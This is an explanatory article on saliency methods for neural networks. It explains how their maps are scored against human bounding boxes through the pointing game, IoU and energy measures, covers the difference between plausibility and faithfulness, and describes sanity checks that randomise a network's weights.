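# Judging the plausibility of saliency methods: bounding boxes in computer vision and the missing human ground truth for language models

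## What saliency methods produce and what it means for them to be plausible

A saliency method explains a single prediction of a trained neural network by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, mattered to that prediction. Together, these saliency scores make up a saliency map, which people usually view as a heat map laid over the input. Researchers developed several of the best-known methods for image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied them to text models. Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction.

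Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, discuss a model that was given the words "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and predicted "are" as the next word. They explained this prediction with three methods, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and each gave different scores. Ding and Koehn expect "companies" to score high because it is plural and calls for "are". They expect large negative scores for "U.S." and "Europe", which are singular and would sooner lead to "is". These expectations come from English grammar. Whether the model in fact used "companies" to predict "are" depends on its internal computation, and nobody has a record of that to check against.

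### What a language model predicts

The model in this example is a language model: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Ding and Koehn's largest model). From the embeddings its layers compute a raw score $s_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

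$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model generates text one token at a time, running again for each one. Each token is therefore a separate prediction with its own saliency map, which covers only the tokens before the predicted one.

A saliency method can explain either the raw score or the probability. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried both in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. The choice matters because a token can raise the probability of "are" without changing its raw score, by lowering the score of "is".

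### Five ways to compute a score

Here $f(x)$ is the output that the method is meant to explain, and $x_i$ is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel in one colour or one entry of an embedding.

**The plain gradient** is the derivative of the output with respect to that number:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates using the gradient as a saliency measure with a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ shows how much its pixel matters to the output. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the output with respect to the image. One backward pass computes all of them. If a pixel's gradient is large, a small change to that pixel would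 change the output a lot.

The gradient measures something narrower than importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ accounts for the output's entire value.

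**Gradient times input** multiplies the derivative by the value itself:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is exactly what $x_i$ adds to the total. In a deep network, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains, it is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a black pixel can never get a score, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background leaves out the ball. They also suspect that some of the crispness of such maps comes from edges in the photograph rather than from the network. In the one-variable example, the score is still 0.

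**SmoothGrad**, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with a little random noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ added:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}$$

Their reason is that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart and that the network classifies alike, so the gradient at any one point means little. They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They chose both figures by looking at the maps because, in their words, "there is no ground truth" for a quantitative evaluation. They also concede that the speckle in a raw gradient map may correctly describe a network that really uses scattered pixels. Eight years later, *Training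 Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the method.

**Integrated Gradients** deals with the flat stretch. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, walk in a straight line from it to the real input, and add up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

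In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and one half times 2 gives a score of 1. This equals the full change in the output because the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Choosing a baseline is awkward. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no valid input, and defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

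**Erasure** uses no gradients. It takes a part of the input away, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$\text{score}_t = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } t)$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper on image classifiers, did this by covering portions of a picture. With text one can delete a word or put a zero embedding in its place. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, use a relative version. With $S = -\log P$ for the correct label, and $S_{\neg w}$ for the same quantity after the erasure of word $w$, the score is

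$$I(w) = \frac{S_{\neg w} - S}{S}$$

(Their paper prints the numerator in the opposite order, but its reported scores and its interpretation of the signs match the order used here.) A negative score means that the model does better without the word. When one of their sentiment classifiers judged the favourable line "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, meaning that the word had pulled the model away from the right answer. In the one-variable example, replacing 2 with 0 gives a score of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

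A second toy function from Sundararajan and colleagues suggests that these methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ and the baseline at zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it sets the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost-sharing and averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input one half. Erasure gives each input 1, since setting either to zero brings the output down to zero. All three maps are defensible, even though it is clear how the function works. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their own Integrated Gradients result to the Shapley-Shubik one.

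Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an input with $d$ parts needs $d$ scores, but there is only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring properties such as completeness, but Wang and colleagues warn that these may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

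### From embedding entries to words

On text, the gradient methods produce one number for each entry of each embedding, and nobody wants to read 1,024 scores for the word "companies". Simonyan and colleagues had a small version of this problem with colour pictures, where each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and they kept the largest of the three gradients in absolute size. For words there are two common solutions. With $e_t$ for the embedding of word $t$ and $g_t$ for the list of its gradients, one can take the length of the gradient vector or its dot product with the embedding:

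$$\text{score}_t = \lVert g_t \rVert \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{score}_t = e_t \cdot g_t$$

The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the entries of the embedding. Suppose a word has the two-entry embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 3). The gradient's length is about 3.0, which makes the word look important, but the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, which makes the word evidence against the prediction. Ding and Koehn rejected the length partly because it can never be negative, so it cannot separate "companies" from "Europe" as their test requires.

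They also compared the dot product with the length on newspaper sentences, checking whether the highest-scored noun had the same number, singular or plural, as the verb that the model predicted. SmoothGrad maps of their largest model passed 84 percent of the time with the dot product and 59 percent with the length. Plain gradient maps passed 55 percent of the time with the dot product and 60 percent with the length. Much of SmoothGrad's advantage in this test thus depended on how they combined the entries, which is easy to mistake for a minor detail. A result for "SmoothGrad on text" means little unless the reader knows which method was used for that step.

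### Plausibility and faithfulness

The grammar check tests a map's plausibility, or whether it looks right to someone who knows English. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. They insist on separating it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A saliency map is plausible to the extent that its scores match what people expect the model to have relied on, and faithful to the extent that they match what it did rely on.

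An example from Poerner and colleagues shows how a faithful explanation can seem implausible. They trained classifiers to sort posts from internet discussion groups by topic. One post in the electronics group, by Joel Kolstad, has the subject line "Can Radio Freq. Be Used To Measure Distance?" The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the whole collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier has probably learned to treat it as a sign of electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. If the classifier relied only on the surname, a map with all its weight on "Kolstad" would be entirely faithful, yet most readers would think it was a mistake. The same readers would accept a map that put all the weight on "Radio Freq.", even though the classifier ignored those words.

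The false but convincing map is the more dangerous of the two. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies the model and will deviate from it on some inputs. They therefore consider it more useful to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Researchers still use both the definitions and the graded view, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

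Faithfulness is hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. One can erase the top-scored parts of an input and see whether the prediction changes, but a text with missing words or a picture with scrambled pixels may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguishes errors caused by the disturbed data from those caused by a misbehaving model or a misbehaving saliency method. Because nobody knows what the model relied on, it is unclear what a saliency map can be checked against.

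### Two meanings of "saliency"

Early work in computer vision checked saliency maps against human annotations, often bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the main object in a picture. Vision researchers use the word "saliency" for two different tasks, which makes this check look more straightforward than it is.

In one of them, a program receives a picture and has to find what stands out to people. The saliency map is the program's output, and human annotations are the right standard by definition, since the task is to predict human perception. In the other task, the one described so far, the map is an account of how a network reached some other output, such as the label "gazelle". *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) involves both, because it examines the inner workings of networks that predict saliency in the human sense.

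Even careful work can conflate the two meanings of saliency. Ding and Koehn mention early vision studies that used human annotations to judge the reliability of saliency methods, but the one they cite, a 2013 paper by Jiang and colleagues called *Salient Object Detection*, belongs to the research on what stands out to people. A program for that task succeeds when it finds the object that people marked. If a map that explains a classifier also matches the marked object, this shows only that the high scores lie where people see the object, and the classifier may have relied on something else in the picture.

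## How vision researchers scored saliency maps against bounding boxes

The 2013 paper by Jiang and colleagues belongs to salient-object detection, a field that grew out of attempts to predict where people look in a picture. According to a survey by Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2014), the field has developed mainly since 2007, and its programs try to separate the most noticeable object in a picture from everything else. One of its standard collections, MSRA-B, holds 5,000 photographs on which nine people drew rectangles around whatever they considered the most salient object. For the longer version of the 2013 paper, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2014) traced the object inside each rectangle by hand, so that every pixel was labeled as object or background.

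Their program cuts a picture into regions and describes each region with 93 numbers. Some measure how the region's colour and texture differ from those of other regions or of a narrow strip along the picture's edge, and others record properties such as its size and position. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, turns the 93 numbers into a saliency score. They trained the forest on 3,000 of the photographs and their human-drawn outlines.

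This procedure uses no classifier, so there is no prediction for the map to explain, but Ding and Koehn cite the 2013 paper as an early test of saliency methods.

The scoring is still worth knowing, because researchers who study classifiers took over parts of it. The map gives each pixel a value from 0 to 255. One chooses a threshold, keeps the pixels above it, and compares the kept pixels $M$ with the pixels $G$ that people marked:

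$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Jiang and colleagues repeated this for every threshold from 0 to 255. They also plotted, at each threshold, the share of object pixels that the program kept against the share of background pixels that it kept by mistake. The area under that curve is 1 for a perfect map and about 0.5 for guessing, and their program reached 0.971 on the 2,000 MSRA-B photographs that they had held back. A common single-number alternative is the F-measure, a weighted average of precision and recall:

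$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Borji and colleagues report that researchers often set $\beta^2$ to 0.3 in the F-measure to give precision more weight than recall, because a program can reach perfect recall by marking the entire picture. *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification* (2018) applies the same F-measure to a map from inside an image classifier and credits the measure to salient-object detection.

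### Turning a map into a box

Bounding-box tests of classifier explanations began as a way of finding objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest using a large collection of labelled photographs. The task was to locate the object in each photograph. Their network had learned only from labels for whole pictures, an approach that *Grad-CAM* (2016) calls weakly supervised localisation.

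The highest-scored pixels might cover only the most distinctive part of the object, so Simonyan and colleagues passed the map to a segmentation program that models the colours of the object and the background and uses them to fill in the rest of the object. The result beat their own 2012 entry, which had an error of 50.0 percent on the same data even though it had learned from annotated locations. The 2013 winner, which also learned from annotated locations, had an error of 29.9 percent.

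Class activation maps, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, made the procedure more popular. They work on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture and produce a stack of coarse grids, each one recording where some visual pattern occurs. In a suitable network, the last step averages each grid $A_k$ into one number and adds up these averages with a weight $\omega_k$ for each grid and class. A class activation map applies the same weights to the grids themselves, before the averaging, so the positions survive:

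$$\text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients instead, which makes the idea usable on networks without that averaging step.

Wang and colleagues set out the usual way of scoring such a map. One keeps every region whose score exceeds 20 percent of the map's maximum, draws a box around the largest connected piece, and compares this box with the one that a person drew. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

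$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{map}} \cap B_{\text{human}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{map}} \cup B_{\text{human}})}$$

An IoU of at least 0.5 normally counts as a success. A predicted box that is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width only just passes, with an IoU of exactly 0.5. The localisation error is the share of images that fall below the threshold.

Researchers have to choose a threshold for which pixels to keep, and their choice affects the score. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) set the threshold at $\alpha$ times the map's mean score and drew the tightest box around all the pixels above it. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5 and chose the best one for each saliency method on a separate set of images. A method's score therefore depends on both its maps and a threshold chosen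 to suit them.

### The pointing game

The same paper introduced a test with no threshold to tune and no box to draw from the map. Zhang and colleagues took each object category present in a picture, computed a saliency map for that category, and looked up the single highest-scored point. If the point lay on any annotated object of the category, they counted a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

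They computed this separately for each category and averaged the results, so bottles count as much as people even if far more people appear in the images. They called it the pointing game because the network has to point at the object. The experimenter supplies the category, so the score doesn't depend on whether the network would have recognised the object unaided.

Zhang and colleagues widened each annotated region by 15 pixels on all sides because class activation maps are very coarse (seven cells along the shorter side in their experiments), and rounding would otherwise turn some hits into misses. They also reported a separate score for difficult pictures, since pointing at an object that fills the frame is trivial. A picture counts as difficult for a category if objects of that category cover less than a quarter of it and at least one other category is present.

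The pointing game checks only the map's highest point, so a map that peaks on a dog counts as a hit even if most of its weight is on the surrounding lawn. Some researchers found this too lenient, and *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended version that counts a hit or a miss for every point above a threshold. The experimenter sets the threshold by choosing what share of the map's total score to include, and can plot accuracy as that share grows.

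*Score-CAM* (2019) dispenses with the threshold again. Its energy-based pointing game adds up all the scores inside the human box and divides by the sum over the whole picture:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{box}} \text{score}_i}{\sum_{i} \text{score}_i}$$

The ratio makes sense only if no score is negative, so signed maps must be converted first. No fixed ratio counts as a pass. The natural comparison is with a map that gives every pixel the same score, whose ratio equals the share of the picture that the box covers. *Score-CAM* reports a ratio above 60 percent for its own method and notes that object outlines would be more accurate than boxes.

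The pointing game and its energy-based version can score the same method very differently. *G-CAME* (2023) compares two ways of explaining object detectors, programs that find and label objects. The older method, D-RISE, put the highest point of its saliency map inside the correct box 86 percent of the time, but only 18.4 percent of the map's energy fell there. The newer method, G-CAME, scored 98 percent and more than 65 percent on the same two measures.

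### One picture, two maps

An invented example shows how the three scores can differ. Suppose a photograph of 400 by 400 pixels is divided into 100 squares, each 40 by 40 pixels. A dog stands on the grass, and a person has drawn a box around it that covers 30 squares, six wide and five high. A ball lies in front of the dog, in the square just outside the box.

One saliency method gives the square with the dog's nose a score of 16. The three squares that form a two-by-two block with it on the dog's face get 12 each, and the other 96 squares get 0.5 each, for a total of 100.

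- **Pointing game.** The highest point is on the nose, inside the box, which makes a hit.
- **Thresholded box.** A fifth of the maximum is 3.2, so only the four face squares remain. The box around them shares 4 squares with the human box, and together the two cover 30, so the IoU is 4/30, or 0.13. This is a clear failure. A lower threshold does not help, because below 0.5 the box suddenly takes in the whole picture, with an IoU of 0.30.
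- **Energy.** The face contributes 52 and the other 26 squares inside the box contribute 13, so 65 percent of the energy lies in the box. A uniform map would have 30 percent there.

Suppose another method gives each of the dog's 30 squares a score of 2, the ball's square 5.5, and each of the remaining 69 squares 0.5. The total is again 100. The highest point is at the centre of the ball's square, 20 pixels outside the box, so it falls beyond the 15-pixel margin and counts as a miss. The threshold is now 1.1, and only the dog and ball squares exceed it. The tightest box around them is seven squares wide and five high. Its IoU with the human box is 30/35, or 0.86, which passes easily. The energy is 60 percent.

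The nose map does better in the pointing game and the ball map on the box test, while their energies are nearly equal. All three scores are computed from the maps and the bounding box, without any knowledge of the classifier.

### What Zhang and colleagues found

Zhang and colleagues ran both the pointing game and the thresholded-box test, and their own method, Excitation Backprop, ranked near the top in one and near the bottom in the other. Excitation Backprop starts with all the credit at the output for one category and passes it backwards through the network. Each artificial neuron divides the credit it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their activity times the weight of the connection. Connections with negative weights get none. For example, if a neuron has three inputs with activities 2, 1 and 5 and weights 3, 2 and −1, the products are 6, 2 and −5, so the first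 input gets 75 percent of the credit, the second gets 25 percent and the third gets none.

On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, this version of the method still highlighted the zebra in the map for the elephant. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which also computes a map for a hypothetical "not an elephant" output. This output has the same weights as the elephant output, but with their signs reversed. The method subtracts the second map from the first, which cancels whatever the two have in common, and keeps only the positive values.

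For the pointing game, they used the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC07, with the annotated boxes as the expected evidence (the part of the input that a test treats as the right answer). They also used 40,137 validation pictures from COCO, which has 80 categories and more crowded scenes, but scored those maps against masks that follow each object's outline. For the box test, they used about 50,000 ImageNet pictures, each labelled with its dominant object. The table gives their results with GoogleNet, one of three image classifiers in the study. Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation are older methods that also send a signal backwards through the network, under different rules.

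| Method | VOC07, all (%) | VOC07, difficult (%) | COCO, all (%) | COCO, difficult (%) | ImageNet box error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 | – |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 41.6 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 | 57.8 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 48.1 |
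| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

The pointing-game columns show accuracy, where higher is better, and the last column shows errors, where lower is better.

The top row gives a baseline for judging the others. It always points at the middle of the picture, ignoring both the network and the picture's content, and it was right 69.5 percent of the time on VOC07. The gradient scored 79.3 percent, less than ten points better. With CNN-S, another of the three classifiers, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 percent, slightly below the baseline.

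The reason is that people tend to compose pictures with the object in the middle, which Borji and colleagues call centre bias. They note that in studies of where people look, a plain blob at the centre often outperforms purpose-built programs. Jiang and colleagues found that 98 percent of the pixels in a 15-pixel strip along the edges of MSRA-B pictures belonged to the background.

On COCO the centre rule falls to 27.7 percent, and every method also scores lower. COCO's crowded scenes are one reason, and another is that it uses outlines instead of boxes, which makes the targets smaller. A point on the grass between a dog's legs is a hit on VOC07 but a miss on COCO, unless it falls within the 15-pixel margin. The contrastive method's lead over the gradient nonetheless grows from 5.8 points to 11.2. The contrastive method does best in 69 of the 80 COCO categories, and its advantage is especially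 clear for small objects such as ties, remote controls and baseball bats.

The methods rank differently in the ImageNet column. The contrastive method misses the 0.5 mark on 57.0 percent of pictures, and only layer-wise relevance propagation does worse. The non-contrastive version has the lowest error in the table, 38.7 percent, although the contrastive version beat it comfortably in every pointing game. Zhang and colleagues explain that subtracting the second map usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, like the nose in the invented example, whereas maps score better on the box test when they cover the whole object. The tuned thresholds fit this explanation, since the contrastive maps did best with $\alpha$ at 0, the loosest setting, and the gradient maps did best with $\alpha$ at 5.

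These results do not settle which of the two versions is more plausible. That depends on whether one expects a good explanation of "dog" to pick out a spot on the dog or the entire animal, and the human-drawn box does not indicate which. Zhang and colleagues did not need to decide. They wrote that they wanted maps that were good at locating things, beyond explaining a classifier's decision, and for that purpose it is reasonable to keep one version for small objects in busy scenes and another for large ones.

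The classifier also affects the ranking. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, reimplemented the pointing game and ran it on two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Their centre rule scored 69.6 percent on VOC07 and 27.8 percent on COCO, almost the same as before. On VOC07 with VGG16, the contrastive method scored 79.9 percent, well below Grad-CAM's 86.6. With ResNet50, it scored 90.7 percent, slightly above Grad-CAM's 90.4. The plain gradient's score fell from 76.3 percent with VGG16 to 72.3 with ResNet50.

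Fong and colleagues tested a method of their own, which looks for a region of a given size that keeps the network's score for a category as high as possible when the rest of the picture is blurred. The pointing game requires a highest point, but this method's masks have none because each pixel is either in or out. To get one, they computed masks of four different sizes, added them together and blurred the sum. They used smaller masks on COCO because its objects are smaller. Their method came first on VOC07 with VGG16, at 88.0 percent, but this figure reflects the adding and blurring as well as the masks.

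### Where the boxes came from

These researchers could all use bounding boxes already drawn for object detection. A detector must identify and locate the objects in a picture, so it needs correctly labelled examples for training and testing. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes the main collections. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 9,963 pictures with a box around each object from 20 everyday categories, such as dogs, chairs and trains. COCO has about 328,000 pictures, in which paid online workers labelled some 2.5 million objects in several stages, an average of 7.7 per picture. There are also specialist collections. For one of these, paediatric radiologists at a hospital in Graz marked 67,771 fractures, implants and other findings on 20,327 X-rays of children's wrists.

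Reusing existing bounding boxes made the tests inexpensive, and it also determined what they measured. The annotators of VOC and COCO had marked where objects were. Nobody asked them which part of a dog identifies it as a dog, or what a classifier should look at, and researchers only later used the boxes to score saliency maps.

The tests also require annotated images. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports pointing-game results on ImageNet but none on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, because BloodMNIST has no bounding boxes.

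### How researchers use the tests in 2025 and 2026

Box tests are still routine, but many recent studies explain vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The gradient-skipping method just mentioned scores 0.868 in the pointing game on one such network, ViT-Base, and 0.831 on another, DeiT-Base. *DAVE* (2026), which also explains vision transformers, measures the energy inside the official ImageNet boxes and adds a second test on grids of several pictures.

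In their review of explanations for object detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list the pointing game and its energy-based version among the common measures. They classify both as measures of "fidelity", which they define as whether an explanation reflects the features that the model used. This is hard to defend, because a box drawn by a person contains no information about the model. The box can be used to judge plausibility, and they come closer to saying so when they call the pointing game "human-centric" in the same list.

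*Playing the network backward* (2026) examines what happens when several pixels tie for the highest score. Quantus, a widely used software library, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. This rule hardly matters for methods that score each pixel separately, because their maps usually have a single maximum. But LIME and KernelSHAP score whole patches of similar pixels, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the top score, and only one has to lie on the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of these two methods' advantage. Averaging every map down to the same coarse grid also brought the leading methods' scores closer together. Zhang and colleagues had earlier added their 15-pixel margin for a similar reason, to help coarse maps.

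A more basic problem is that some methods now get perfect scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests saliency methods on eight networks and finds box-based pointing scores of 1.00 on several of them. When it measures energy against the objects' exact silhouettes instead, the scores on three of the networks drop to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, where a random map would get 0.18. The ranking also changes. Grad-CAM seemed to dominate under the boxes, but under the silhouettes it was matched or beaten on five of the eight networks by VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. The paper adopts the silhouette measure as its main one and keeps the box version only for comparison with earlier work. Because the target and the scoring method both changed, the drop does not show how much of the problem came from the boxes and how much from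 looking only at the highest point.

Boxes have even reached models that write text, as long as the text is about a picture. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), a model that handles both images and language reasons about a picture in written steps, and a separate model draws boxes around whatever a step mentions. The saliency map comes from attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that govern how much it draws on each image patch, averaged over the tokens of the step. With $u$ for the patches inside the boxes, the score of a step is the mean saliency there divided by the highest saliency anywhere in the picture:

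$$\phi = \frac{\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{p \in u} \text{sal}(p)}{\max_{p}\, \text{sal}(p)}$$

This formula gives higher scores to even coverage than to a sharp peak. On the invented photograph, with the squares as patches, the nose map would score 0.14 and the ball map 0.36, even though the ball map's highest point is not on the dog. The expected evidence also no longer comes from humans, because the boxes are another model's predictions, which can be wrong.

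## What agreement with a human annotation does and does not show

A person who draws a box around a dog records where the dog is. To get from this record to a verdict on a saliency method, one has to make three assumptions:

1. The classifier labels the picture correctly.
2. A classifier that labels the picture correctly relies on the object and not on its surroundings.
3. A good saliency map puts its high scores on whatever the classifier relied on.

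If all three assumptions hold, a map is good when its high scores fall on the object and bad when they fall elsewhere. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, point out that the pointing game, IoU and the localisation error all presuppose this conclusion. The third assumption only restates what faithfulness means. The first two are claims about the classifier and need to be tested on it.

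### When the classifier does not use the object

The pointing game does not ensure that the first assumption holds, because the experimenter supplies the category. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the output layer of each network for the new categories, since accuracy was not their concern. If a network gives "sink" a very low probability on a photograph of a sink, it may have found no evidence of a sink, and the map has no obvious place to peak. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, remark that in this game a saliency method is only as good as the underlying classifier. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by computing box scores only for pictures that their network had classified correctly. This makes the first assumption true but leaves out the wrong predictions, which often most need explaining.

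The second assumption can fail even when the label is right. Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures from their own experiments, in which the map for "sink" highlights the faucet and the map for "skis" highlights the ski poles. They attribute this to faucets often appearing with sinks, and ski poles with skis. A network trained on labels for whole pictures only has to detect whether a sink is present, and a faucet is a good sign of one. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, the network did use the faucet and the map showed this correctly, but the map still counts as a miss in the pointing game.

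| | Map peaks on the sink | Map peaks on the faucet |
|---|---|---|
| **Network relied on the sink** | Hit, faithful map | Miss, unfaithful map |
| **Network relied on the faucet** | Hit, unfaithful map | Miss, faithful map |

Learning which row applies requires an experiment on the network, such as painting over the faucet and checking whether the output for "sink" falls.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues treat a very similar map as a finding about the network. They trained a network to predict about 18,000 tags for stock photographs and applied it to a picture of two adults and a child. The map for "father" lay mostly on the child, and they concluded that the network's concept of a father may depend strongly on a child being present. If they had scored this map against a box around the man, it would have counted as an error.

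Some misses are caused by the saliency method. Sagemüller and Verdier's method gradually replaces a picture with a blurred copy, searching for the order of replacement that preserves the classifier's output for as long as possible. The parts that survive longest get the highest scores. Sagemüller and Verdier have to smooth the masks because tiny alterations can otherwise change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the original picture. On one photograph of a dog, heavy smoothing moved the highest point into a corner, in front of the dog's nose, although the mask still preserved enough of the head for the classifier to recognise the dog. They attribute this error to the smoothing rather than the classifier.

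The same ambiguity affects whole benchmarks. On 1,000 COCO pictures, Sagemüller and Verdier's method scored 49.3 percent in the pointing game, against 57.1 for Grad-CAM and 26.0 for always pointing at the centre. They leave open whether scoring below Grad-CAM is a defect, since a method that is more sensitive to odd behaviour in the classifier would also miss the annotated object more often.

### Hits from maps that ignore the classifier

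Even if all three assumptions hold, they establish only that a good map lies on the object, and a bad map can lie there too. The centre rule, for example, scores well on VOC07 without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a more worrying example, the edge detector, which is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. It has no training data and no classifier to explain, yet its output looks strikingly like the maps of some saliency methods and can seem to pick out what matters for the label.

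They therefore proposed two checks that need no human annotation. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. At each stage they computed a new map and measured its similarity to the original, for instance by ranking the pixels of both maps by score and correlating the ranks. They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

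In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same network with entirely random weights.

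The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone who looked only at the picture would not have noticed that the map had stopped distinguishing evidence for the label from evidence against it.

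The bird remains visible because both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the picture shows through even if the gradients are random. The effect is strongest on the handwritten digits, where the black background always scores zero, so all the non-zero scores lie on the digit. A box test on such pictures would give a near-perfect result even for a network that had learned nothing.

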